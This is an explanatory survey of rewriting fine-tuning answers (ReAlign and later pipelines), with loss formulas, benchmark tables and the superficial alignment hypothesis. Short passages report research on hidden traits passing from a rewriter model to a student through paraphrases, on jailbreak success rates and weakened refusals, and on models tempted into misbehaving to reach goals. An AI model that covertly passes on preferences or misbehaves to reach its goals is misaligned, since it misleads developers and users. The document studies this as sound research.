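# Reformatting training data to improve the alignment of language models

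## What a fine-tuning example contains and what reformatting changes

Reformatting a language model's training data means rewriting existing examples, each a prompt paired with an answer, to change their form while keeping their content the same as far as possible. For instance, a dense paragraph becomes a numbered list, or a stock refusal becomes a short explanation of why the request is dangerous. Experimenters then train one model on the rewritten examples and another on the originals, and compare the two.

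The models in these experiments differ in how much training they already have. A base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a large body of text. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* that this objective does not equip a model to understand or prioritise human preferences. Further training on requests and good answers produces an instruction-tuned model, and if that training also covers refusing harmful requests, the model is safety-trained. The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers token by token. Developers often fine-tune the model again later on narrower data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) study this second round in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, using data that includes medical, programming and science answers. The training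 data can be reformatted for either round.

### The loss counts every token of the answer

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so as to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a prompt and an answer made of the tokens r₁ to r_T, Yang and colleagues give it as

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid \text{prompt}, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the training answer, given the prompt and that answer's earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the sum, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss therefore comes mostly from tokens that the model was unlikely to write by itself.

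The loss is summed over the answer tokens only. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) expresses this as a mask that multiplies the loss by 1 for each answer token and by 0 for each input token. The usual reason, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that the model has to learn to respond to questions, and loss on the prompt would partly train it to predict them. By contrast, *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) trains on the instruction as well, except for the fixed markers of the prompt template. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes adjustable weights for prompt and answer, partly because full weight on the answer may lead a model to overfit to common response patterns.

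The formula gives every token the same weight, regardless of its meaning. A heading, a list number, a line break or an opening "Certainly" counts as much as the token that carries the result. If every answer in a dataset opens with the heading "Analysis", the model learns to write that heading by the same process by which it learns the arithmetic below it, and probably sooner, since the heading never varies.

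Perplexity is the same loss, averaged over the tokens and put through the exponential function. Take an answer of three tokens to which a model gives the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

$$L = \ln 2 + \ln 4 + \ln 8 = \ln 64 \approx 4.16$$

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp(L/T) = \exp(4.16/3) \approx 4$$

On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a one-token heading to which the model assigned probability 0.01 is added at the front, and the other three probabilities stay the same, the total loss over the four tokens rises to 8.76 and the perplexity rises from 4 to about 8.9. In an answer of several hundred tokens, the effect would be slight. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so an answer with low perplexity under one model may have high perplexity under another.

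### One answer in four versions

How many three-digit integers below 500 have at least two equal digits? The question comes from Open-Platypus, a collection of about 25,000 mostly scientific and logical problems. The answer there counts all the candidates, subtracts those whose digits all differ, and arrives at 112. Cut down to its arithmetic, it runs:

> There are 4 × 10 × 10 = 400 three-digit numbers below 500. Of these, 4 × 9 × 8 = 288 have no two digits the same. So 400 − 288 = 112 have at least two digits the same.

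A change of layout alone could look like this:

> **Solution**
> 1. There are 4 × 10 × 10 = 400 three-digit numbers below 500.
> 2. Of these, 4 × 9 × 8 = 288 have no two digits the same.
> 3. So 400 − 288 = 112 have at least two digits the same.

A second model, asked to put the paragraph in its own words, might return:

> There are 4 × 10 × 10 = 400 integers from 100 to 499. Of these, 4 × 9 × 8 = 288 have three different digits, so the other 400 − 288 = 112 repeat a digit.

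And a version with added reasoning might be:

> There are 4 × 10 × 10 = 400 three-digit numbers below 500, because the first digit can only be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Of these, 4 × 9 × 8 = 288 have no two digits the same, since each digit used is no longer available for the next place. So 400 − 288 = 112 have at least two digits the same.

The numbered version changes only the format. Deleting the heading, list numbers and line breaks restores the original text, which a simple program could verify. The reformatting adds few tokens, but it also changes the loss on the original tokens because each now follows different text. For example, predicting "There" after a heading and a list number is different from predicting it as the first word of an answer.

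The reworded version keeps the sums but changes almost every other token. It still counts as reformatting because a reader learns the same thing from it. String comparison can't confirm this, so a person or a model has to judge whether the meaning is the same. Rewording can easily add small details. For example, "From 100 to 499" states a range that the original left the reader to work out.

The version with added reasoning keeps every word of the original but adds two reasons that were not in it, so it is not reformatting. (The uncut Open-Platypus answer does explain its multiplications, so a rewriter working from that text would only have had to keep those explanations.) Counting word edits would wrongly suggest that the rewording alters the content more, because it changes about two-thirds of the answer while the added reasoning changes a little over a third. Only the added reasoning alters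 the content.

Rewriting in practice is rarely as clean as any of these. *Reformatted Alignment* (2024) introduces ReAlign, a method in which a language model recasts answers into a layout suited to the task. The paper includes a rewrite of this same problem that adds headings and numbered steps and moves the reasons into a separate list after the calculation. The rewrite also states the result twice in nearly the same words and drops the original's remark about the assumption that the second digit may be zero. These changes don't make the answer wrong, but a model trained on the rewrite learns from the new layout, the reordered reasoning, the repetition and the omission all at once.

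### Where reformatting ends and other methods begin

Three other ways of improving training data are easy to confuse with reformatting. The first is selection, which keeps some examples unchanged and discards the rest. The second is to have people write new examples. LIMA, a well-known dataset that Yang and colleagues describe, combined these two methods. Of its 1,000 pairs, 750 came from existing sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and people wrote the other 250. The third is to generate new examples with a language model. In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 expanded a small set of human-written instructions into a large set with answers.

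The third method, often called distillation, is copying a stronger model. The stronger model receives only the prompt, and the student model trains on its response. For the three-digit problem, the stronger model might list the cases one by one or get the count wrong, and the student would learn that approach or that mistake. Reformatting differs in principle because the rewriter also receives an existing answer and is meant to preserve its content.

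The difference between reformatting and distillation is less clear when a capable model does the rewriting. The rewriting prompt in *Reformatted Alignment* limits the model to changing the format while keeping the meaning and information intact, but it also requires the revised answer to be correct. A model that detects an error therefore has a reason to fix it, and the correction comes from the model's own knowledge, as in distillation.

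The longer answers are another hint that ReAlign changes more than layout. Solutions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, grew from an average of 131 tokens to 328. Some of that growth may be headings and repetition, as in the three-digit rewrite, and how much is new reasoning is unclear from the averages alone. Another published example clearly adds content. The original answer to whether a robotic vacuum can clean both carpets and hard floors was the single word "True", and the rewritten answer is a paragraph on navigation, cleaning schedules and a particular Roomba model. The addition was deliberate, since ReAlign supplies search results for factual questions of this kind, but it means that a model trained on the rewritten dataset is taught facts as well as format.

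Even a rewriter that adds no facts may pass on its preferences to a model trained on its text. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested this with paraphrases in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt declaring a love of dolphins, and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no telltale keywords. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases that the same rewriter had produced without the system prompt. The gap was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant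 for owls. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the gap for dolphins was still 18.1 points.

A declared love of dolphins is an artificial trait, and because the rewriter and student were the same model, the experiment cannot show how much a different rewriter would pass on. There is also evidence that such effects are fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained open models on number sequences generated by a copy of the model that had a particular trait. The trait carried over when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small matrix added to them, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in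 12.9% when tested without one. It is unclear whether the paraphrase result has the same cause, because this study used number sequences and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. LoRA is in any case common in research on reformatting, and Li and colleagues use it for all their fine-tuning.

This makes it harder to tell whether the new layout improved a model trained on rewritten answers, because anything else the rewriter added may also be responsible. A fair test needs another dataset in which the same rewriter rewords the answers but keeps their original layout.

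### Two senses of alignment

Researchers call a model aligned when it gives answers that people prefer, and also when it refuses harmful requests. A model can meet the first standard while failing the second, for example by answering a request for bomb-making instructions with a clear, well-organised and accurate list. Only the first standard applies to the three-digit problem, which contains nothing to refuse. Training that helps a model meet one standard may also make it worse at the other, and several studies have found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

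To judge which answers are preferred, experimenters mostly rely on a model judge, a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. Model judges are inexpensive and reasonably consistent, but formatting may sway them. When *Reformatted Alignment* compared the readability of answers before and after applying its method, human judges declared more ties than GPT-4 did. The paper suggests that GPT-4 may have responded to surface format where people read more closely. If so, model judges will tend to favour reformatted data whether or not the answers have improved in any other way.

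For refusals the standard measure is the attack success rate. Let Q be a set of harmful requests, M(q) the model's response to request q, and J a judge that returns 1 for an unsafe response and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues compute

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{100}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} J(q, M(q))$$

so that lower is safer. The word "attack" can mislead. In the formal treatment by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, an attack may disguise the request or add text designed to defeat the refusal, but it may also leave the request exactly as it was. Much depends on which kind a study uses. Before any fine-tuning, the version of Mistral that Li and colleagues tested had a rate of 16.0% on plain harmful questions and 93.8% on questions strengthened with known attack techniques.

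The judge J can be a person, a search for refusal phrases or another language model, and the choice can change the result as much as the training does. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 selected harmless examples and gave it 520 harmful requests. The success rate was 94.6% when they counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, but 71.0% for the same responses when they counted only those to which GPT-3.5 gave the top harmfulness score of 5. A rambling reply that never says "I cannot" counts as a success under the first rule but may well not under the second.

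*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six evaluators. Five rely on a language model, and they turn scores into verdicts at different cut-offs. Each harmless response that a judge wrongly flags raises the measured attack success rate. For such reasons, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates from different studies often cannot support claims about which system is safer. They also note that most of these studies equate safety with refusal, which researchers increasingly question. Comparisons within one study that use the same requests and the same judge are more reliable, and they matter most for reformatting.

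### The parts of an example that can change

An experimenter can change an answer's layout or its wording, as in the three-digit versions. Safety datasets often use the same refusal sentence for many different harmful requests, so the model trains repeatedly on the same few target tokens. Rewriting each refusal to address its particular request replaces that repeated sentence with text that depends on the prompt.

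The remaining part, the prompt, works differently from the other three. Under the usual mask, its tokens add nothing to the loss, so the model learns to produce the answer when the prompt is present but does not learn to produce the prompt itself. Changing the system prompt can therefore affect when the learned behaviour appears without changing any training target. Similarly, in the experiment by Nief and colleagues, the wolf preference largely disappeared when the test prompt no longer matched the training prompt.

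## How answers are rewritten into a layout suited to the task

*Reformatted Alignment* (2024) introduced ReAlign, a method that rewrites answers but not prompts. A layout that suits a calculation would not suit a poem, so ReAlign first sorts the questions by task and then applies a different layout to each task. For some tasks, it also searches the web before rewriting. It then uses a set of filters to choose whether the rewrite or the original answer goes into the training data.

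### Choosing the layout

The starting point is a dataset of n pairs, {(q₁, r₁), …, (qₙ, rₙ)}, in which q is a question and r its existing answer. A classifier C assigns each question one of 46 tasks:

$$t_i = C(q_i)$$

The task determines the format fᵢ, a written description of what a good answer looks like. The classifier takes only the question as input.

The robot-vacuum question, whose existing answer is "True", is a fact-verification task, and the format for that task is the answer followed by an explanation. The email format is much longer, with nine points that include a subject line, a salutation, a signature with job title and contact details, and a reminder to proofread.

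The researchers gave the commercial chatbots GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard several requests for each task, then wrote candidate formats by hand, drawing on the responses. Four people who had not designed the formats then picked the one they preferred for each task.

The classifier is LLaMA-2-13B fine-tuned on 1,395 labelled questions, about 30 per task. It chose the right task for 112 of 143 test questions (78.3%). Each task had only two to eight test questions, too few to show which tasks the classifier handles badly.

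The task label determines whether ReAlign rewrites an answer at all, as well as which layout it uses, so a wrong label can cause either decision to be wrong. ReAlign doesn't rewrite answers for 11 of the 46 tasks, including stories, poems, translations, summaries and role play, on the grounds that no standard layout suits them. The worked example in the code released with *Reformatted Alignment* is "Give three tips for staying healthy". The classifier should label this as advice giving, which is also one of the 11 tasks, so ReAlign should leave the answer unchanged. If the classifier chose "recommendations" instead, ReAlign would search Google and rewrite the tips.

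### Searching and rewriting

Web search applies to five tasks: open questions, fact verification, recommendations, how-to instructions and explanations. ReAlign sends the question to Google and keeps up to five snippets as evidence Eᵢ. A rewriter, GPT-3.5 in the published experiments, then produces the new answer r̂ᵢ:

$$\hat r_i = \text{LLM}(q_i, r_i, f_i) \quad \text{or, with evidence,} \quad \hat r_i = \text{LLM}(q_i, r_i, f_i, E_i)$$

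The prompt tells the rewriter to first check whether the format meets the requirements of the question, then apply it if it does and copy the existing answer if it doesn't. The paper calls this adaptive rewriting. For example, someone who asks for a one-line email should not get one with nine parts.

The rewriter needs the question for more than this check. Li and colleagues gave their rewriter only the answer, and in one case it worked out the result of some code instead of restructuring the code. They assume such failures are rare in their data but describe them as very difficult to detect.

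In the robot vacuum example, the format required an explanation and the original answer had none, so the rewriter took one from the search results. It copied a sentence about navigation and cleaning schedules almost word for word from the first snippet. A product review in the results named the Roomba 694 as its top pick for hardwood floors. The rewrite says such models are "known as top choices", which turns one reviewer's opinion into a general reputation. According to another snippet, robot vacuums lack the power to deep clean and are best on floors other than carpet, but the rewrite says only that they "may" lack the power to deep clean carpets. The verdict is still "True", but 82 of the 83 words in the new answer were not in the old one.

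There is no search for email requests, but the email format can cause the same problem. If the original email has no signature, the rewriter must ignore that part of the format, insert a placeholder or make up a job title.

ReAlign generates two rewrites of each answer and keeps the longer one. This guards against truncated output but also favours padding. How strongly it favours padding depends on top-p, a sampling setting that limits the rewriter to the most likely next tokens. The paper gives a top-p of 0.1, which usually leaves only one candidate token, so the two rewrites should be nearly identical. The example command in the released code sets top-p to 1, which allows the rewrites to differ more, so keeping the longer one has more effect.

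### What the filters catch and miss

GPT-3.5 sometimes returned only the sentences it had changed. ReAlign therefore restores the original answer whenever the rewrite is less than half as long. Three further rules apply to particular tasks:

- For code, ReAlign restores the original if only one of the two versions contains code.
- For exam questions without mathematics, it rejects a rewrite that lacks the correct result.
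- For planning, it restores the original if the question contains no word such as "plan", since the classifier has then probably made a mistake.

The length rule sets a minimum but no maximum, and any rewrite of "True." is long enough to pass. The published rules also include no check that a rewrite keeps the result of a mathematics problem, although such a check would be easy to write for problems with a numerical answer.

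The researchers compared 100 rewritten answers from Open-Platypus with the originals by hand. They judged 40 rewrites better, 40 equally good and 20 worse. Of the 20 worse rewrites, seven resulted from classifier errors and six from the rewriter not following its instructions. In another five, the rewriter had changed a correct answer, and the remaining two were incomplete. If the sample is typical, the rewriter changed a correct answer in about 350 of the roughly 7,100 rewritten answers in Open-Platypus, though a sample of 100 makes this estimate imprecise. The sample also contains no answers that the classifier wrongly excluded from rewriting, so it understates how often the classifier made mistakes.

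### How much of each dataset changed

The paper counts an answer as rewritten if its edit rate exceeds 0.2. The edit rate is the number of words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. In the robot vacuum example, the edit rate is 82/83, or about 0.99.

| Dataset | Share rewritten | Average tokens before | Average tokens after |
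|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Platypus (science and logic) | 28.5% | 225 | 207 |
| No Robots (human-written requests and answers) | 15.9% | 212 | 212 |
| Alpaca (model-written requests and answers) | 29.9% | 66 | 72 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 100% | 131 | 328 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 100% | 244 | 375 |

Most answers in the three general datasets stayed much as they were. Only a little over a quarter of the answers in "reformatted" Open-Platypus were reformatted, so any effect on a model trained on it comes from those answers. For the two mathematics datasets, the researchers switched off the adaptive check and forced a rewrite of every answer.

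Rewriting did not generally make the text longer. Open-Platypus became 18 tokens shorter on average. If nearly all of that reduction came from the rewritten answers, they lost about 63 tokens each, despite the rule that picks the longer rewrite. The large increases are in mathematics, where the format requires five separate parts, from an analysis to a conclusion.

Rewriting was cheap even in 2024. The listed costs for all five datasets add up to about $25, including the searches.

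### Taking out retrieval and the adaptive check

To separate the effect of the layout from that of the retrieved facts, the researchers made another version of Open-Platypus without retrieval. In a third version they kept retrieval but forced every rewrite, whether or not the format fitted the question. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B on each:

| Training data | General score | Knowledge score | Factuality score |
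|---|---|---|---|
| Original Open-Platypus | 6.18 | 39.65 | 5.1 |
| ReAlign | 6.24 | 41.35 | 5.5 |
| ReAlign without retrieval | 6.18 | 40.6 | 5.3 |
| ReAlign with forced rewriting | 6.17 | 39.8 | 5.6 |

The general score averages several chat benchmarks that rely on model judges. The knowledge score averages two benchmarks of reasoning and exam questions. For factuality, the model answered 100 factual questions, and GPT-4 rated its answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with reference answers.

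Forced rewriting lowers the general score from 6.24 to 6.17. *Reformatted Alignment* suggests that forcing a layout onto every answer overrides what some questions asked for, which teaches the model to follow instructions less closely. Forced rewriting gives the highest factuality score, probably because more rewrites bring in more retrieved text. The explanation for the lower general score is plausible, but a difference of 0.07 is small on a scale of about ten points, and the table has a single score for each version, with no measure of how much it would vary across repeated training runs.

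Without retrieval, the general score falls by 0.06 to 6.18, the same as for the original data. On this dataset, then, the new layout without retrieved facts brought no measurable gain in general answer quality. This doesn't show that retrieval produced the whole gain, however, since a difference of 0.06 could easily be noise. Open-Platypus has about half as many questions as Alpaca, but searching for it cost $0.80, compared with $5.20 for Alpaca, which suggests that few of its questions went through a search at all. The low number of searches also explains why the hand check of 100 rewrites found no errors caused by bad evidence, since the sample probably contained little evidence.

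Factuality rises from 5.1 to 5.3 without retrieval and to 5.5 with it, so half of the gain doesn't depend on search results. The rewriter may have corrected some answers from its own knowledge, or clearer training answers may have helped. The gains are again small. A rise of 0.2 over 100 questions is 20 rating points in total, which three answers moving from 2 to 9 would more than account for.

### Later pipelines check the rewrite more closely

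ReAlign attributes many of the bad rewrites to GPT-3.5 and proposes using GPT-4 or a model trained specially for reformatting. Pipelines from 2025 and 2026 use stronger rewriters, such as GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4.1. A stronger rewriter should make fewer mistakes, but it also has more knowledge of its own that it could add to the answers.

Later methods differ from ReAlign mainly in how they check rewrites. ReAlign relies on length and keywords, which cannot show whether a rewrite has altered a claim. *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025), which rewrites answers to questions about images, adds a review stage in which a language model examines each modified answer. The reviewer must write its judgement as a sentence, because a "yes" or "no" alone proved less accurate. *DataOrchestra* (2026) applies a similar check to pretraining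 text. Its verifier compares the versions before and after rewriting, looks for lost content, factual errors and surface noise, and writes instructions for the next attempt. In a manual review of a sample, its verifiers' verdicts agreed with human judgement more than 83% of the time, which makes them useful for filtering, though up to one in six may be wrong.

Checks matter even more when a pipeline rewrites the same answer repeatedly. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) compares a loop that only rewrites with one in which a judge must prefer each new version to the last. Without the judge, the loop kept bad revisions along with good ones, so answers grew wordier and worse. Adding the judge raised quality from round to round and stopped the process when another rewrite no longer helped. Requiring the judge's approval is a better rule than keeping the longer of two rewrites, provided the judge doesn't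 favor length or decoration.

### From one format per task to feedback on each answer

ReAlign uses one format for every answer to a given type of task, such as writing an email or solving a problem. Several later pipelines instead base each rewrite on what is wrong with the particular answer. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, uses a judge to score each answer on several dimensions. If an answer fails, the rewriter receives the weakest dimension and the judge's comment on it, and makes one attempt to improve that aspect while staying faithful to the source passage. The same judge scores the result, and the answer enters the dataset only if it passes. ReAlign restores the original when a rewrite fails, but CuratorKIT does not, because its original has already failed. Using the same judge twice risks teaching the rewriter, which receives the judge's comments, to pass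 the judge's check without improving the answer.

The revision prompt in *Experience is the Best Teacher* (2026) is stricter about content. It lists which criteria a draft meets and which it doesn't, asks for the fewest edits that would meet the rest, and forbids unsupported facts. The prompt is used for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts, but it doesn't depend on that method. In the robot vacuum example, its rules would allow a short explanation but not the remark about the Roomba's reputation.

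*Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) changes the data more than ReAlign does. Its first cycle merges existing examples into new question-answer pairs and checks that each question has enough context and a direct answer. The second cycle, which resembles reformatting, leaves the question unchanged and revises the answer until it meets all the criteria or reaches a limit on attempts.

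People can supply the feedback too. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), which improves data for testing models, experts comment on what they liked and disliked in each answer. The rewriter must preserve any layout they praised and may restructure only where they asked for it. It must also add answers to the experts' follow-up questions, using its own knowledge if necessary, so even this careful procedure changes content.

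Such additions are riskier in specialised subjects. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) uses ReAlign as its baseline because ReAlign is good at expanding short answers that give little reasoning, like those in the paper's dataset. But it argues for a pipeline designed for cybersecurity, since models that generate instructions in complex fields tend to invent details and depart from what experts intended.

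### Conversations with several turns

ReAlign rewrites only the first answer in a conversation, and its researchers warn that this could harm later turns. The answers may change style partway through the conversation, or a follow-up question may refer to a sentence that the rewrite removed. On the page for GAIR's *ReAlign-No-Robots*, the reformatted version of No Robots, a user reports that the system prompts and follow-up turns are missing. If so, a comparison with the full original dataset would measure the effect of losing them as well as the new layout.

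Later work gives the rewriter the conversation as context. *DeepThink* (2025) has GPT-4-turbo refine each answer with the related dialogue in view, score it for relevance, completeness, clarity, accuracy and actionability, and use the feedback in the next round. *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) gives GPT-4.1 a summary of the conversation so far instead of the full text, along with the client's latest question and the agent's original answer. A pattern-matching filter then removes leftover noise. The rewriter cannot check its answer against details that the summary omits, so it may contradict them.

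### Rewriting towards safer behaviour

Most of these pipelines aim for answers that people prefer. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, describes rewriting answers to make a model's conduct safer. The researchers used scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave to reach its goal. They first trained the model on its own responses to similar scenarios, keeping only the ones in which it resisted the temptation. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the responses to include deliberation about the model's values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%.

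The drop from 15% to 3% is much larger than anything in the Open-Platypus ablations, but it can't be attributed to layout, because the rewrite also added reasons that the original responses lacked. The training scenarios also closely resembled the test, and Anthropic itself considers training directly against an evaluation a poor approach.

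## What a better layout does for general answer quality

On ordinary questions, models fine-tuned on reformatted answers score slightly higher with model judges than models fine-tuned on the originals. *Reformatted Alignment* illustrates the difference with a word problem about the total price of ten books of three kinds. A model trained on the original Open-Platypus data writes an equation in words, substitutes the numbers and gets 280 dollars. A model trained on the ReAlign version gets the same total but works out the three amounts in a numbered list. It then adds the heading "Correct result and conclusion", which closely follows the format description given to the rewriter. Since both answers are correct, a judge's preference for either one reflects its presentation.

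### Six comparisons on chat benchmarks

The researchers fine-tuned two base models, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, on three general datasets, once with the original answers and once with the ReAlign version. They tested the models on three benchmarks. In AlpacaEval, GPT-3.5 chooses between the model's answer and a reference answer. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades two successive answers in a conversation, and in Vicuna-Bench it grades single answers. The researchers divided the AlpacaEval win rate by ten, then averaged it with the other two results and the grades that another judge model, Auto-J, gave the AlpacaEval answers. This composite score has a scale of about ten points.

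| Model and data (original → ReAlign) | AlpacaEval win rate, % | MT-Bench, first answer | MT-Bench, second answer | Vicuna-Bench | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, Open-Platypus | 55.7 → 58.2 | 6.69 → 6.89 | 5.16 → 4.86 | 8.28 → 8.45 | 6.18 → 6.24 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, No Robots | 44.3 → 48.1 | 5.80 → 6.04 | 5.15 → 5.20 | 7.31 → 7.51 | 5.44 → 5.65 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, Alpaca | 46.1 → 49.2 | 5.55 → 5.83 | 4.16 → 4.71 | 6.55 → 6.84 | 5.17 → 5.44 |
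| Mistral-7B, Open-Platypus | 59.6 → 61.3 | 7.29 → 7.43 | 5.88 → 6.18 | 8.96 → 8.86 | 6.66 → 6.74 |
| Mistral-7B, No Robots | 44.2 → 48.3 | 5.95 → 6.14 | 4.94 → 4.79 | 7.32 → 7.68 | 5.45 → 5.68 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 51.2 → 52.7 | 6.06 → 6.50 | 5.26 → 5.03 | 7.14 → 7.33 | 5.67 → 5.79 |

All six composite scores rise, by between 0.06 and 0.27 points. No single rise means much without a measure of how much scores vary between training runs, but a rise in all six is harder to attribute to chance. If reformatting had no effect, the probability of that would be 1 in 64, or somewhat higher because the comparisons share datasets and judges.

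The first answer in a conversation improved in all six comparisons, by 0.25 points on average. The second answer improved in three and got worse in three, with an average change of 0.04. ReAlign rewrites only the first answer of each training conversation, so the layout seems to help mainly in the position where the model has seen it. The inconsistent second-answer scores also distort the composite score. On Alpaca, LLaMA-2-13B gained 0.27 points and Mistral-7B only 0.12, but with first answers alone the gains would be 0.24 and 0.21.

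Rewriting more of a dataset did not bring a larger gain. ReAlign changed a much larger share of Open-Platypus than of No Robots, yet for both models the composite score rose by more than 0.2 with No Robots as the training data and by less than 0.1 with Open-Platypus. The models trained on Open-Platypus already had the highest scores, which left less room for improvement. Its science and logic problems also have less in common with the chat questions in the benchmarks.

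### Readability, knowledge and refusals

People and GPT-4 compared the readability of paired answers to Vicuna-Bench questions, one from LLaMA-2-13B trained on the original data and one from the same model trained on data reformatted with ReAlign. The researchers chose this benchmark because it contains little code or mathematics, so judges could concentrate on format. ReAlign improved readability on all three datasets, most clearly on Open-Platypus, where the improvement in GPT-4's judgements was 18.7%. The researchers had told GPT-4 that a well-organised answer is better, so the result mainly confirms that the model uses the layout of its training data when it answers new questions.

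Fine-tuning for better chat can make a model lose some of its knowledge. The researchers checked for this with two sets of exam and reasoning questions, BIG-Bench Hard and AGIEval. A model scores only by choosing the correct option, so layout cannot affect the result. LLaMA-2-13B showed no sign of damage from the reformatted data, and its scores changed little apart from a clear rise on AGIEval with the Open-Platypus dataset.

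One of ReAlign's 46 task types covers requests that a model should turn down, but none of the tests measured whether the models refuse harmful requests. The composite gains are therefore not evidence that the models became safer or less safe.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the usual explanation for why a model improves when the layout of only a minority of its training answers changes. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, its long first training on general text. Alignment then teaches it which of the formats it has already seen to use when talking to people. If so, a fairly small set of examples in the right format should be enough to teach this.

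LIMA is the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, which combine varied prompts with answers in a uniform style. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of the leading chatbots of April 2023, and rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 58% with Google's Bard. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. In a separate experiment, training a smaller model on up to sixteen times as much data from one source brought no improvement. But adding just 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in live dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model to hold a conversation, so LIMA probably had most of that ability already.

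The experiments show that a small amount of data can have a large effect, but they don't isolate the effect of format. When Zhou and colleagues removed the filters from their Stack Exchange data, the model's score fell by half a point on a six-point scale. Those filters had excluded answers for style, such as those written in the first person, but also for quality, such as those with few votes. LIMA also shows that the two senses of alignment can differ greatly. With 13 safety examples in its training data, it gave unsafe responses to 4 of 10 malicious test prompts.

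Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing a chat version of Llama 2 with its base model. They had the chat model answer 1,000 questions and checked how the base model ranked each token in the answers. The base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Most disagreements were over stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and the openings of lists. The models mostly agreed on the words that carried the facts. For instance, in answer to a question about the smallest dog breed, the base model would also have written "Chihuahua".

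These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. At each position the base model was given everything the chat model had written so far, and supplying "Chihuahua" after a well-formed half-sentence is much easier than starting the answer. Lin and colleagues point out that base models writing on their own often repeat the question or invent further ones. Some tokens also matter more than others. The models often differ on words such as "cannot" and "sorry", and one of these near the start can turn an answer into a refusal.

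Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour from a base model without training it. Their method, URIAL, puts a system prompt and three example answers before the user's question. A plain example answer to a question about renewable energy would be a short list such as "Solar energy, wind energy". The URIAL version greets the user, explains each source in a numbered list and ends with a friendly summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the models' answers from 1 to 5 on six aspects. Llama-2-7B averaged 3.18 with three plain examples and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the 4.47 of the fully trained chat version.

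This is close to a test of reformatting, except that the reformatted answers are in the prompt instead of the training data. But the restyled examples also explain things that the plain ones only name, and the average response grew from 87 words to 200. About a third of the gain comes from the safety score, which rose from 1.97 to 4.29 once the prompt included two things unrelated to layout, an instruction to avoid harmful content and a sample refusal.

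### Style is quick to learn, reasoning is not

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, had already found that a convincing style can hide a lack of substance. They fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's output, and crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models were no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. When asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, a fine-tuned model copied ChatGPT's layout of overview, list of differences and summary, but got the differences completely wrong.

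Their work concerns distillation, but it is also relevant to reformatting. It gives a reason to doubt that preference ratings measure anything beyond style, even when the raters are people. It also partly supports the hypothesis, because a larger base model improved results far more than additional imitation data did, as one would expect if abilities come mostly from pretraining.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) compared models by both their accuracy and a model judge's preferences. It fine-tuned one copy of the base model Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K. The copy trained on mathematics solved 46.5% of the test problems and the LIMA copy 14.7%. When GPT-4o compared their answers in pairs, it nevertheless preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the other copy's 0.24%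 of the time. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model, by 57% to 20%.

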